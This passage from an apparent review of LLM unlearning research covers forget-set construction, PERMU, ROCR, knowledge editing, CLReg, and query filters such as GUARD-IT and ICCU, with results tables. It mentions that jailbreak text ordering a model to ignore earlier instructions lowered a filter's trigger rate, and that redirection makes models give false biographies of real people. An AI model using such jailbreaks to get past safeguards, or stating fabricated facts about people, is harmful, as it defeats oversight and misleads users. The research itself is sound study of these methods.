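UPCORE preserved much more of the model's usefulness than the other two lists and forgot about as much. The questions dropped from the list were nearly forgotten too, with their score falling from 1.00 to 0.05. Forgetting therefore spread to facts that weren't on the list, which are further from the listed examples than a paraphrase would be. The same spread also reached neighbouring facts that the model was supposed to keep. Their score fell from 0.82 to 0.19, and UPCORE reduced this damage only slightly.

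Dropping unusual questions is also less safe than dropping random ones. With gradient ascent, the questions left out at random scored 0.02, less than half the score of those that UPCORE dropped. Both scores are low, but if a person's record were an outlier, the model would forget it only if forgetting spread from other people's records.

The results on rephrased questions provide little evidence about whether forgetting carries over. Patil and colleagues plot forgetting against retention as training proceeds and report the area under the curve. When they measured retention on neighbouring facts, the area for rephrased questions was 0.431 for the complete list, 0.426 for the random one and 0.449 for UPCORE. UPCORE's small advantage could come entirely from better retention. The rephrasings were also very close to the originals. For example, "The headquarters of Northeastern University is in"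 became "Northeastern University headquarters is in".

### Writing a list from a topic name

UPCORE needs an existing list, and for a broad subject someone has to write one. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* uses a language model to write it. Its three-stage process takes only the name of a domain and produces a synthetic textbook, which serves as the forget set. The paper reports that these textbooks work at least as well as lists compiled by experts, and that the unlearned model keeps its general abilities.

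A synthetic list that performs as well as an expert's saves labour, but that doesn't mean it covers the subject. The biology knowledge that Doshi and Stickland removed with WMDP's own documents largely came back with further training, and a synthetic list could have the same problem.

An outside model may also write about things the target model never learned and omit things it did. BiForget, a method by Xu and colleagues, avoids the first problem by having the target model write the list itself. For a whole domain, BiForget starts from a few seed terms and prompts the model for varied texts about the domain's people, things and ideas. It then uses adversarial prompts to draw out knowledge that ordinary prompts miss. For a single statement, it prompts the model for rephrasings, so that the model unlearns more than one sentence template.

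BiForget stops when new texts add little variety, as measured by their positions in embedding space. This saves computation, but varied texts can still omit facts. A hundred texts about Stephen King could cover his novels, films and childhood without mentioning his birth year. The model's output may also leave out facts it has learned, as Gemma's apparently did when Wang, Niu and colleagues searched it for supporting facts.

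### Searching the training corpus

A developer with access to the training corpus can also use it to find what belongs on a list. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) examines this approach for requests that a model stop reproducing a song or a book. These requests are narrower than most in the literature, since the model should still know what the work is about. They also seem ideally suited to a list, because the text to suppress is fixed.

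A model may have learned the text from documents that aren't copies of the work. Lines from Rick Astley's "Never Gonna Give You Up" appear in a Python file on GitHub, as filler text on Stack Overflow, in a newspaper report about a flash mob and in a sandwich review. Jha and colleagues searched for the lyrics in a corpus prepared for the later stages of training the Olmo 3 models. Matching stretches of at least five words covered 94% of the lyrics, and stretches of at least 25 words covered 56%. The matches came from at least 147 documents.

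Even this search finds only identical text. A change in capitalization or spacing can break a match, and translations and paraphrases never match. The models that Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues retrained could still complete deleted passages, mainly because of near-duplicates that an exact search misses. A looser search finds more near-duplicates, but also more text unrelated to the request.

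A search of the corpus can match text that is older than the work. About 20% of "Red Terror" by The Weeknd matches the corpus in stretches of at least seven words because the song quotes a poem from 1910. A list built from those matches would make the model unlearn the poem. Two models can continue parts of another of his songs, "Drive", even though it came out after they were trained. Its chorus is so repetitive that the opening lines largely determine what follows. Since the song isn't in the training data, no search there can find the source of that ability.

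### CleanSlate

To measure how well such searches work, Jha and colleagues built CleanSlate, a benchmark of 4,616 hit songs from 1970 to 2025 and 50 books, most of them from Project Gutenberg. They slide a window over each work and give the model 100 characters at a time. A passage counts as extractable if the model assigns a probability of at least 0.001 to the exact next 100 characters. At that threshold, the exact text would appear about once in a thousand sampled continuations.

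A request names 50 works (38 for one of the models) that the model can partly reproduce. The tests measure how many passages from those works can no longer be extracted, and how many passages from all other works were also lost. They also include short factual questions about the works, such as where the Dursleys make Harry Potter sleep, and six tests of general ability.

Jha and colleagues compared four lists on six models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They built two with BM25, which ranks documents by the words they share with the query, searching part of Olmo 3's pretraining data for one and the later-stage corpus for the other. A third came from a search for the longest exact matches. The last, which they call "evaluation-aware", contained all the passages used in the test. The table gives averages over the six models with SimNPO. The first two columns show the reduction in extractable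 passages, and the other two show changes in percentage points.

| List | Requested works | Other works | Questions about the works | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, pretraining text | 21.4% | 23.4% | −1.1 | −0.5 |
| BM25, later-stage text | 20.5% | 26.1% | −1.5 | −1.0 |
| Exact matches | 21.6% | 26.2% | −1.2 | −0.4 |
| Tested passages | 99.4% | 86.3% | −6.5 | −5.5 |

The lists from the corpus searches suppressed the other works slightly more than the requested ones. Results varied greatly between models. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo model lost 43% to 45% of the requested passages and 31% to 36% of the others, while the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model and Qwen3-8B lost less than 3% of the requested ones. Other developers trained four of the six models on different data, so the searches may have missed those models' actual sources. That can't be the whole explanation, because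 the smaller Olmo model hardly changed either.

The list of tested passages covers everything in the test. Training on it suppressed nearly everything requested, as expected from training on the test itself, but the forgetting wasn't selective. Llama-3.1-8B lost every extractable passage, from both the requested works and the others. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on factual questions about the works fell by 22 points from about 35%, although the request didn't cover facts.

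This list was also longer, with 8,000 to 67,000 passages depending on the model, compared with 2,400 to 6,400 for the lists from the searches. Each run made a fixed number of passes through its list, so the longer list also meant more training. This could partly explain both its stronger suppression and its greater damage.

### The method matters as much as the list

When Jha and colleagues kept the lists and changed the unlearning method, the picture changed. The table gives averages over Llama-3.1-8B, Olmo-3-7B and Qwen3-8B.

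| List and method | Requested works | Other works | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 on pretraining text, SimNPO | 10.5% | 18.7% | −0.2 |
| BM25 on pretraining text, UNDIAL | 98.2% | 83.5% | −1.3 |
| BM25 on pretraining text, RMU | 32.8% | 35.5% | −12.7 |
| Tested passages, SimNPO | 100.0% | 84.9% | −5.1 |
| Tested passages, UNDIAL | 100.0% | 84.1% | +0.1 |
| Tested passages, RMU | 67.5% | 66.1% | −5.9 |

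UNDIAL suppressed 98% of the requested passages using the same search results that had seemed almost useless with SimNPO. The SimNPO runs were gentle, with one pass through the list and a forget loss weighted one-eighth as much as the retain loss. The UNDIAL runs made two passes and weighted the losses equally. The weak suppression in the first CleanSlate table may therefore be due more to these settings than to what the searches missed.

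With UNDIAL, a rough list and a perfect one gave almost the same results on both the requested works and the others. Much of what the models lost was probably a general ability to recite lyrics and prose, whichever works were on the list. The retain set did not protect that ability, because it consisted of 1,646 passages from Wikipedia. Jha and colleagues kept it fixed to isolate the effect of the forget set. A developer could add other songs and books to the retain set, and Peleg and colleagues' results suggest this might help.

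A record company has no reason to object if removing its lyrics from a model also stops the model from reciting competitors' songs. Losing public-domain books, which anyone may quote, or factual knowledge matters more. UNDIAL did less harm there. When it used the tested passages, scores on questions about the works fell by an average of 2.6 points, compared with 9.6 for SimNPO.

The scores for general ability are less stable than they appear from the averages. With SimNPO and the list of tested passages, Llama-3.1-8B lost 10.4 points on average for a request of 50 works but only 1.5 points for a request of 100. A larger request should not normally do less damage, so a single run doesn't reliably show how much general ability a model loses with a given list.

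Searching a corpus also takes a lot of memory and storage. Jha and colleagues needed only one or two graphics processors to train each model, but their searches used a machine with 3 terabytes of memory and 60 terabytes of fast storage. Those searches covered only about 11% of the pretraining mix. People outside the company that trained a model usually can't run even a partial search, because they don't have the corpus.

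## Do methods aimed at a concept forget more broadly?

A developer may not be able to list every text about Stephen King, but can still name him. Some unlearning methods use a person's name, or the model's internal representation of that person, to decide what to change. Every paraphrase of a question about King refers to him, so a change tied to him should in principle also work on paraphrases the developer didn't list.

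### PERMU

Wang and colleagues designed PERMU to deal with the weak forgetting they had measured in UGBench. It uses a list of questions and answers in which the developer has also marked the subject of each question, usually a person's name. A language model first converts each token into a row of numbers, called an embedding. PERMU adds random noise to the embeddings of the name and leaves the rest of the question unchanged. If the question is about someone's year of birth, for example, the model's input still shows that a year of birth is wanted, but not whose.

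Wang and colleagues disturb the name because the model's predictions are especially sensitive to it. Names scored about 1.9 to 2.6 times as high as other words on a measure of how strongly a small change to a token affects the output.

At each position in the answer, the software computes the next-token probabilities with the original question x and with the disturbed one x′. It combines them into

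target = p(next token | x′) − C × p(next token | x)

and trains the model to predict this target when given the original question. The main experiments use C = 0.1 and add the ordinary retain term. In the invented example below, both predictions come from the model before unlearning, and the text so far is "Stephen King was born in".

| Next token | Original name | Disturbed name | Target | Target, rescaled |
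|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.011 |
| 1950 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.117 | 0.130 |
| 1962 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.108 | 0.120 |
| All others | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.665 | 0.739 |

The targets add up to 0.9, so the last column shows them divided by 0.9. Training lowers the probability of "1947" from 90% to about 1% and spreads the rest of the probability over answers that would be plausible for a stranger.

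If the disturbed probability of "1947" were 0.05, its target would be 0.05 − 0.09 = −0.04. Taken literally, the loss would then keep improving as the probability of "1947" approached zero, as in gradient ascent. Wang and colleagues don't explain how they handle negative values, but they show that C matters a great deal. On Phi-1.3B, PERMU left reworded answers at 29% with C = 0 and at 3% with C = 0.3, the weaker and stronger settings compared earlier.

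### Stronger forgetting or broader forgetting?

The table shows LLaMA2-7B's answer probability, in percent, on the reworded TOFU questions. "Best other method" is whichever of the 13 methods in UGBench scored lowest.

| Method | 1% to forget | 5% to forget | 10% to forget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 15.48 | 12.29 | 12.10 |
| PERMU | 14.75 | 30.14 | 37.99 |
| Best other method | 29.07 | 53.37 | 41.18 |
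| Prompt only | 68.98 | 64.23 | 64.53 |

When 1% of the data is to be forgotten, PERMU lowers the model's score to the reference's level, but with longer lists the score stays above it. If we use the prompt-only score in place of the original model's, about a third of the original model's lead over the reference remains at 5% and half at 10%.

The listed questions show a similar decline, with answer probabilities of 16%, 39% and 48%. Using the earlier estimates of the original model's scores, 99% on listed questions and 71% on reworded ones, the share of knowledge that remains on the 5% split is

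listed: (39.2 − 14.6) / (98.9 − 14.6) = 0.29

reworded: (30.1 − 12.3) / (70.6 − 12.3) = 0.31

For gradient ascent, both shares were 0.82. PERMU therefore removed far more, but it had no clear advantage in reaching the new wording, because both methods' forgetting carried over almost in full. The comparison is a little uncertain because the usefulness score for this split is 64.9 in the table with the listed questions and 61.2 in the table with the reworded ones, so the figures may come from different runs.

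PERMU's stronger forgetting also affected the retained TOFU questions, where it lowered the answer probability to 88%, compared with 97% for the retrained reference and at least 94% for every other method. Its overall usefulness score was still the highest, because that score also covers real authors and world facts, on which the model chose correct answers with more confidence than the reference did. That gain doesn't make up for facts lost about the other invented authors, who most resemble the people to forget.

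On Harry Potter, PERMU left reworded answers at 57%, compared with 63% for NPO and 20% for the reference. PERMU lowered ROUGE to 70, while every other method left it at 84 or higher, so PERMU changed more of what the model wrote.

Questions about aliases are a better test of whether a method makes a model forget the person and not just the name. After PERMU, LLaMA2-7B gave the right answers to UGBench's alias questions a probability of 80%, compared with 83% after gradient ascent and 17% for the reference. PERMU's noise covers "Prince Charles" in the training questions, but the training never involves "Charles Philip Arthur George". PERMU had a larger lead over gradient ascent on reversed questions (57% against 70%) and one-step questions (70% against 91%), but these scores are also far from the reference.

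### ROCR

*LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* proposes rank-one concept redirection (ROCR), a method that needs no list of facts. It changes one matrix in the model so that King's name produces the internal representation of someone else, such as Donald Trump.

Each layer of the model contains a multilayer perceptron, whose first step produces a row of activations, k. Its second step multiplies them by a matrix W, and the layer adds the result, v = Wk, to its running representation h of the text. Earlier research found that, by the last token of a name, the early layers have gathered much of the information that identifies the person. ROCR intervenes at that token.

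The software runs five sentences containing King's name through the model and averages the activations at the last token of the name, which gives k_f. The matrix turns these into the output v_f, and the layer's representation of King is h_f. Sentences about Trump give his representation, h_t, in the same way. To move the model from King to Trump, the output for k_f has to become

v_r = v_f + (h_t − h_f)

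The required change in the output is therefore R = h_t − h_f.

An unrestricted change to W would also affect other subjects. To prevent this, the software records activations from 100,000 Wikipedia entries and computes a projection P, which removes from any row of activations the directions that those entries use. It then looks for a matrix D that minimizes

‖(W + DP)k_f − v_r‖² + ‖DP‖²

The first term is small if King's activations produce the new output, and the second is small if the weights change little. Since Wk_f = v_f, the first term equals ‖DPk_f − R‖². Setting the derivative with respect to D to zero gives

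(DPk_f − R)k_fᵀP + DP = 0

and solving for the change in the weights, Δ = DP, gives the paper's formula:

Δ = R k_fᵀP (k_f k_fᵀP + I)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. With u = Pk_f, the part of King's activations that survives the projection, this simplifies to

Δ = R uᵀ / (1 + u·u)

A column of numbers multiplied by a row is a matrix of rank one, hence the method's name. For any activations k, the output changes by

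R × (u·k) / (1 + u·u)

Suppose activations had only two components, King's were (3, 4), and those from the Wikipedia entries were nonzero only in the first. Then u = (0, 4) and u·u = 16. King's activations receive 16/17, or 94%, of the full change. Another subject with activations (5, 0) receives none, and a sentence in which King's name produces (3, 2) receives 8/17, or 47%.

This explains why redirection could work across wordings. The model processes text from left to right, so nothing after the name can alter the activations at the name. A question and a fill-in-the-blank sentence that both begin with "Stephen King" receive the same change at that point. The same reasoning suggests that redirection could miss the reversed question about a horror novelist born on September 21, 1947. That question doesn't contain King's name, so there is nothing to redirect until the model has written the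 name. The ORT questions that the paper prints all name him.

### ROCR's results by format

ORT, the paper's benchmark, tests four question formats. For each format, the table compares ROCR with whichever of refusal training, DPO, gradient ascent and NPO reduced the forget score most. Each cell shows the relative drop in answer probability, in percent, first for facts to forget and then for facts to keep. A minus sign means the probability rose.

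| Format | Llama, ROCR | Llama, best trained method | Mistral, ROCR | Mistral, best trained method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 71 / 3 | 58 / 48 | 59 / 7 | 53 / 27 |
| Fill-in-the-blank | 60 / 8 | 53 / 21 | 45 / 6 | 55 / 32 |
| Multiple choice | 24 / 3 | 20 / 8 | 19 / 2 | 11 / 12 |
| Spelled answer | 29 / 2 | 19 / 14 | 22 / −3 | 80 / 72 |

ROCR's clearest advantage is that it preserves the facts the model should keep. It never reduced retention of these facts by more than 8%, while the trained methods often damaged them heavily. In the two cases on Mistral where NPO caused more forgetting than ROCR, it also did much more harm to the facts to keep.

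The results still depend heavily on the form of the question. Multiple-choice items cover the same facts as the blanks, but ROCR lowered Llama's multiple-choice score by only 38% of the possible fall to the 25% expected from guessing, compared with 60% of the possible fall on the blanks. For gradient ascent, the figures were 31% and 49%. The multiple-choice effect was 63% as large as the effect on blanks for both methods, so ROCR again made Llama forget more, but its effect didn't carry over better to multiple choice. On Mistral, ROCR's effect did carry over better, with a multiple-choice effect about two-thirds as large as its effect on blanks, compared with only an eighth for gradient ascent.

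ROCR shows a similar weakness when the model spells out its answers. It reduced the probability of Llama's direct answers by 71%, but that of the same answers written letter by letter by only 29%. If ROCR had completely redirected King to Trump, the format of the answer should hardly matter. The redirection is probably only partial, and other clues in the prompt, such as King's middle name and date of birth, may help the model recover.

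One redirection with this method took 21 seconds on a single graphics processor, compared with about two minutes for refusal training and 40 minutes for DPO. The 21 seconds exclude the pass over Wikipedia, which the developer has to run once per model, but the times for the other methods also exclude the work of writing their training texts.

### Replacing knowledge with falsehoods

After the redirection, the Llama model answered a question about King's first published novel with *The Art of the Deal*. It wrote that King, "later known as Donald Trump", moved to Queens when he was 11. The paper presents such answers as a strength because they are fluent and reveal no facts about King.

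They are also false statements about a real person. Someone who asks a company to delete their data presumably doesn't want the model to attribute another person's life to them. A user who doesn't know about the redirection can't tell that the answer is wrong, whereas a user who gets a refusal at least knows that the model has no answer to give.

PERMU has the same problem in a less systematic form. When Wang and colleagues asked about the genre of the invented author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, the unlearned model answered "erotica" to the listed question and "mythology" to the reworded one. A retrained reference might also invent an answer, since models often guess about people they know nothing about, so by that standard a wrong answer isn't a failure of unlearning. But ROCR gives the model a specific and mostly consistent false biography, which a model that had never learned about King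 would be unlikely to produce.

The objection is weaker for hazardous knowledge, because a developer may not mind if someone looking for a weapon recipe gets a useless one. However, wrong technical instructions can also be dangerous.

The team also tried redirecting King to things other than Trump. Well-known people worked best as substitutes, and the Basque writer Augustin Chaho, about whom the model knows little, worked less well. Redirecting to random noise made the model forget slightly less than ordinary ROCR did. Another variant, which redirects to a vector optimized to make the model refuse, answers the objection most directly. It outperformed ordinary ROCR in some formats, but its results varied more between formats and were best on direct questions. Avoiding falsehoods therefore brought back some of the dependence on format that ROCR was meant to remove.

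### Knowledge editing used as unlearning

Knowledge editing, a separate line of research, corrects single facts in a model, such as the name of a president after an election. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Editing as Unlearning*, use it for unlearning by making a refusal the new answer. Some of the methods they test are closely related to ROCR. ROME treats a multilayer perceptron as a memory that maps subjects to facts and makes a small change to it. MEMIT does this for many facts at once, and AlphaEdit adds the kind of projection that ROCR uses to protect other knowledge. WISE writes its edits to a side memory, and GRACE stores its edits in a separate codebook.

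Li and colleagues used these methods to remove 40 well-known facts from Llama-2-7B-chat, then had GPT-4 reword the questions. The table gives ROUGE scores based on single words. The model scored 0.82 before unlearning.

| Method | Listed questions | Reworded questions | Facts to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GradDiff | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| DPO | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
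| ROME | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| GRACE | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| WISE | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.69 |

Gradient ascent and ROME broke the model. Among the methods that left it working, AlphaEdit caused the most forgetting under both wordings. Li and colleagues call it the most robust to rewording, but they don't report the original model's score on the reworded questions. GRACE's codebook seems to have had little effect on new wordings, so its score of 0.80 on the reworded questions is probably close to the original model's. If so, AlphaEdit left 10% of the original score on the listed questions and 18% on the reworded ones, while WISE left 34% and 58%. Editing a fact doesn't by itself make forgetting independent of wording, since WISE lost more of its effect on reworded questions than GradDiff did.

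The results were less favourable for facts that the model had learned in fine-tuning. On PISTOL, a set of questions about invented contracts, AlphaEdit cut the score on 20 facts to forget from 1.00 to 0.05, but it cut the score on the facts to keep to 0.25. WISE left the score at 0.94 on the facts to keep and 0.68 on the facts to forget.

A model edited to refuse a question may still not refuse when asked. The model edited with AlphaEdit, for example, replied "204 years ago" when asked who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*. Li and colleagues then had the model write a tailored refusal for each question before editing, such as one that mentions the book instead of just saying "I don't know". The replies became more coherent, and ROUGE on reworded questions fell by a further 0.11 for AlphaEdit and 0.08 for WISE. Merging several questions into a single edit with a shared refusal also helped ROME and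 MEMIT. With 80 facts merged into 16 edits, both came close to AlphaEdit's balance between forgetting and keeping knowledge.

### Contrastive representation shaping

None of these methods trains on paraphrases, but CLReg does. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) introduces it as an extra loss that a developer adds to an existing method such as SimNPO. The loss uses paraphrases to gather the forgotten material in one part of the model's representation space.

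A language model first writes five paraphrases of each listed question. During training, the software averages the activations over the tokens of each text, which gives one row of numbers per text. It then compares a listed question with a paraphrase and with a text from the retain set. With s for cosine similarity, the difference is

m = s(listed, paraphrase) − s(listed, retained)

and the loss for this comparison is

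2τ × log(1 + e^(−m/τ))

where τ is a positive number that the developer chooses. Take τ = 0.1, a similarity of 0.8 to the paraphrase and 0.6 to the retained text. Then m = 0.2 and the loss is 0.025. If training lowers the second similarity to 0.1, the loss falls to about 0.0002. The software also switches off a random share of the activations for the listed question and its paraphrase, but not for the retained text, so that the pair looks slightly different every time.

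If a listed question and its paraphrases have nearly the same representation, changing what the model does with one should also affect the others. This is a reason to expect broader forgetting, but the main results on TOFU don't test it, because they use the standard scores and no reworded questions. They show a better balance between forgetting and keeping other knowledge. For SimNPO on Llama-3.1-8B, the combined score rose from 0.77 to 0.81, and the probability of the listed answers fell from 11% to 2%. For GradDiff, the combined score also rose, but the probability of the listed answers increased from 0.5% to 33%, so its gain came entirely from less damage to the rest of the model.

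MUSE is a more relevant comparison because its forget set consists of passages and one of its tests uses questions about them. On the Harry Potter books, adding CLReg to SimNPO reduced the score for verbatim recall from 0.003 to zero and the score on the questions from 0.34 to 0.27. Adding it to NPO or PDU slightly raised the score on the questions. On the news articles, that score fell for all five base methods, though sometimes by very little.

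Tang and Khanna also varied the layer at which they apply the loss. The table shows their results for SimNPO with CLReg on the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Layer, counted from the end | Forgetting | Usefulness | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.972 | 0.698 | 0.813 |
| 4 | 0.868 | 0.679 | 0.762 |
| 7 | 0.957 | 0.670 | 0.788 |
| 10 | 0.996 | 0.673 | 0.803 |
| 13 | 0.999 | 0.660 | 0.795 |

They conclude that the last layer works best and that earlier layers harm basic knowledge. Usefulness was highest at the last layer, but forgetting was strongest at the two earliest layers they tried, and the fourth layer from the end did worst overall. Other choices mattered less. Comparing each listed question with one retained text instead of 32 lowered the combined score from 0.807 to 0.803. No ablation in the main text compares paraphrases with the random switching alone, so the ablations don't show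 what the paraphrases contribute.

In another experiment, Tang and Khanna trained a 3-billion-parameter model for five epochs with only CLReg and the retain loss, then for ten with ordinary SimNPO. The combined score was 0.77, compared with 0.73 for 15 epochs of SimNPO alone. They take this as evidence that separating the representations makes later unlearning easier. But the first stage had already halved a measure of how much of the listed answers the model could reproduce, so it did some of the unlearning itself.

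### Names, lists and diffuse topics

The methods need different things from the developer.

| Method | What the developer supplies |
|---|---|
| PERMU | Listed questions and answers, with the subject marked in each |
| ROCR | A name, a substitute and a few sentences containing each |
| Knowledge editing | Listed questions, each with a new answer |
| CLReg | A forget set, preferably with paraphrases, a retain set and another unlearning method |

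Only ROCR works without a list of facts, because a single name identifies everything it has to suppress. No single name identifies every question about cybersecurity. A question about getting past a login page may not contain the word "cybersecurity", so redirecting that word would not affect it. A developer could redirect hundreds of technical terms instead, but that would require another list, and many of the terms also appear in harmless questions.

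PERMU has trouble with the same kind of text. Its noise hides who or what a sentence is about, which works for a birth year because the year depends on the person, but the steps of a laboratory procedure may not depend on any single word. Sentences with several subjects are less of a problem. When Wang and colleagues disturbed one randomly chosen name in each Harry Potter question, the probability of the listed answers on LLaMA2-7B was 62%, compared with 56% when they disturbed all the names. Knowledge editing has a similar problem with procedures because it needs a question with a definite answer to replace.

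CLReg can work with documents that have no particular subject, which makes it the most suitable of these methods for a diffuse topic. Tang and Khanna tested it on the cybersecurity part of WMDP with Zephyr-7B. SimNPO with CLReg achieved a combined score of 0.674, about the same as the published 0.677 for RMU, an older method that scrambles activations on listed texts. Like RMU, CLReg depends on which documents are collected and what they leave out.

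## Can query filters or separation during training do better?

Most of the methods so far change the parameters of a finished model. A query filter leaves them unchanged and checks whether a question falls within the unlearning scope. If it does, the system refuses to answer or alters its answer. Separation during training collects the unwanted knowledge in a part of the network that the developer can later delete.

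### The guardrail baselines of 2024

Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024), in *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, compared simple "guardrails" with fine-tuning on three unlearning benchmarks. The simplest guardrail, an instruction in the prompt, had mixed results. Telling Llama-2-7B-chat to answer as if it had never known the Harry Potter books halved a score for how familiar it seemed with them, but also lowered its accuracy on HellaSwag, an unrelated test of common sense, from 58% to 19%. On TOFU, a similar instruction didn't change the replies.

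For TOFU, a filter on the model's output therefore withheld any reply about a forgotten author. The table shows results for forgetting 10% of the authors.

| Filter | Replies withheld, authors to forget | Correct answers, other authors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, asked whether the reply concerns a listed author | 92% | 99.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, asked the same | 93% | 21% |
| Llama-2-7B with a trained classifier | 97% | 93% |
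| Keyword search for the authors' names | 92% | 100% |

Without training, the small Llama model withheld most replies, whether or not they were about an author to be forgotten. It had done better when only 1% of the authors were to be forgotten, and the system still answered 75% of the other questions correctly, so a longer list of names made it a worse filter. The keyword search works well because nearly every TOFU question names the author it is about. The 8% of replies that it missed probably left out the name. The group's later keyword filter, which also searches the question, missed almost none.

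On WMDP, the model gives one-letter replies, which a filter can't classify, so Thaker and colleagues had Llama-2-7B check each question instead, first for its subject and then for whether it would suit a college exam. If the question wasn't suitable, the system told the model to answer incorrectly. This lowered accuracy on hazardous biology from 64% to 48%, compared with 31% for RMU. But accuracy on ordinary virology stayed at 48%, while RMU lowered it to 26%.

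These tests assume that users can reach the model only through the company's service and don't try to defeat the filter.

### Steering the answer when a question matches

Newer filters compare a question's meaning with the list. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, GUARD-IT. It uses a sentence encoder, a small separate model that turns a text into an embedding. GUARD-IT groups the embeddings of the listed texts into clusters and stores the centre of each. A new question triggers the gate if its cosine similarity to any centre is at least 0.55. Otherwise the model answers as usual.

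When the gate triggers, the software changes the model's activations at one early layer. Let p be the average activations of the texts in the matching clusters, and r the average for the retain set. The software first removes from p whatever points in the same direction as r:

v = p − ((p · r) / (r · r)) × r

It then rescales v to the usual length of the activations, subtracts a fraction α of it from the current activations h, and rescales the result to h's original length. Suppose activations had two components and a usual length of 5, with r = (1, 0) and both p and h equal to (3, 4). Then v is (0, 4), or (0, 5) after rescaling. With α = 0.2, subtracting (0, 1) from h leaves (3, 3), and rescaling that to length 5 gives about (3.5, 3.5). The activations keep their length but point less towards the forgotten texts.

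The gate keeps the steering from damaging the model. When Turani and colleagues removed the gate and steered every question with a single vector, the usefulness score of Llama-3.2-1B fell from 0.60 to zero.

They tested paraphrases on the same model with 1% of TOFU to forget. As they increased α, every measure followed the same curve for reworded questions as for the original ones. When they computed the steering vectors from a paraphrased version of the list, the method still worked, but the model forgot less, again equally for both wordings. The gate therefore worked on new wordings, but the strength of the steering depended on having the original texts.

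The agreement between the curves is surprisingly exact. Choi and colleagues found that rewording the questions halved the ROUGE score of the same kind of model before any unlearning, so the curves should differ at least where the steering is weak. They may agree because the paraphrases were mild. Turani and colleagues plot the curves but don't give the numbers.

They attribute the gate's tolerance to the encoder, which was trained to place paraphrases close together. But a gate based on BM25 word matching gave equally good results on the original questions. On TOFU, the gate may therefore rely mostly on the author's name, which a paraphrase normally keeps. The reversed question about King leaves his name out, so it could fall below the threshold even if every paraphrase of the listed question scores above it.

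The gate also missed some of the listed questions themselves. When the forget set was 5% of TOFU, the gate triggered on 86% of them, so about one in seven reached the unmodified model. Wrapping the questions in jailbreak text, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions, reduced the trigger rate to 74%. A lower threshold would catch more but also affect more questions about the retained authors, some of which are already close to the forgotten ones.

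Steering can make a model state falsehoods, as redirecting King to Donald Trump did. One author the models were meant to forget has a father who is a florist and a mother who is a game developer. The steered 3-billion-parameter model said the father was a chef and the mother a florist. The 8-billion-parameter model still gave the right answer.

A refusal would be more honest, but it is harder to get from a small model. Turani and colleagues kept the gate and replaced the steering with an instruction to refuse. On the 1% split, the 1-billion-parameter model's replies then scored 0.80 for overlap with the forgotten answers, compared with 0.50 with steering. A system that withholds the model's reply, as the 2024 filters did, doesn't depend on the model following an instruction.

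### Refusing by rule

Pan and Wang (2026), who also ran the multi-turn experiments on WMDP described earlier, take that approach in *ICCU*. ICCU clusters the listed questions by their embeddings and has a language model write one refusal rule for each cluster. A rule might describe requests for instructions on making hazardous agents. The developer can then discard the list and keep only the rules and the cluster centres.

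ICCU checks a new question in two steps. If the question lies far from every centre, the model answers it normally. If it lies close to one, a language model checks whether it matches any of the three nearest rules. This second step is meant to ensure that harmless questions near a cluster still get a normal answer.

Pan and Wang compared ICCU with a classifier adapted from the 2024 baselines. The classifier is a single layer on top of a frozen language model, trained on both the questions to forget and those to keep. The table shows the percentage of questions that each system refused when the forget set was 10% of TOFU. The figures for the original questions are for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

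| Questions | Classifier, to forget | Classifier, to keep | ICCU, to forget | ICCU, to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100.0 | 0.0 | 92.5 | 0.6 |
| Reworded | 92.0 | 0.2 | 94.0 | 1.4 |
| Spanish | 71.7 | 1.0 | 94.0 | 0.9 |
| French | 49.2 | 0.1 | 93.8 | 1.8 |
| Italian | 17.0 | 0.0 | 93.7 | 1.4 |
| Portuguese | 11.5 | 0.0 | 92.5 | 1.0 |
| Russian | 11.3 | 0.2 | 94.5 | 4.9 |
| Chinese | 6.7 | 0.6 | 90.7 | 27.7 |

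Both systems handled paraphrases well. Of the 400 reworded questions, the classifier missed 32 and ICCU missed 24. The classifier scored perfectly on the original questions partly because it had trained on them, so it shows a mild version of the dependence on wording that affects unlearned models. This dependence was much clearer when the questions were translated.

ICCU still worked in other languages, which Pan and Wang credit to its multilingual embedding model. That is plausible, since ICCU uses the embedding to select which questions to examine more closely. Trying an English-only embedding model on translated questions would test this explanation, but their comparison of five embedding models covers only untranslated ones. In Chinese, ICCU also refused more than a quarter of the questions it should have let through. Pan and Wang suggest that the embeddings of questions it should refuse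 and questions it should let through overlap more in Chinese.

These figures measure how well the filter catches questions, not how often the model reveals facts. A Russian question that gets past the classifier reveals a fact only if the model can answer it in Russian. However, trying each question only once makes a filter look more effective than it is, as it does for an unlearning method.

With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ICCU refused between 93% and 97% of the biology, cybersecurity and chemistry questions in WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, and only 3% of those in MMLU, a test of general knowledge. But the list for biology had 1,273 entries, exactly as many as WMDP has biology questions. Pan and Wang apparently built the rules from the test questions, so the results don't show whether the filter would catch a dangerous question that nobody had listed.

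### What a filter leaves behind

Both 2026 papers acknowledge that the knowledge stays in the weights. Anyone who obtains the weights can run the model without the filter. A filter can therefore meet a request to stop a service from giving out some content, but not a request to undo the influence of particular records.

The filter also creates new data that needs protection. Turani and colleagues warn that their stored vectors come from the data to be forgotten. ICCU's rules are readable, so they are easy to audit and revoke, but a rule that covers questions about a private person presumably has to identify that person. The full set of rules could then serve as a list of people who asked to be forgotten.

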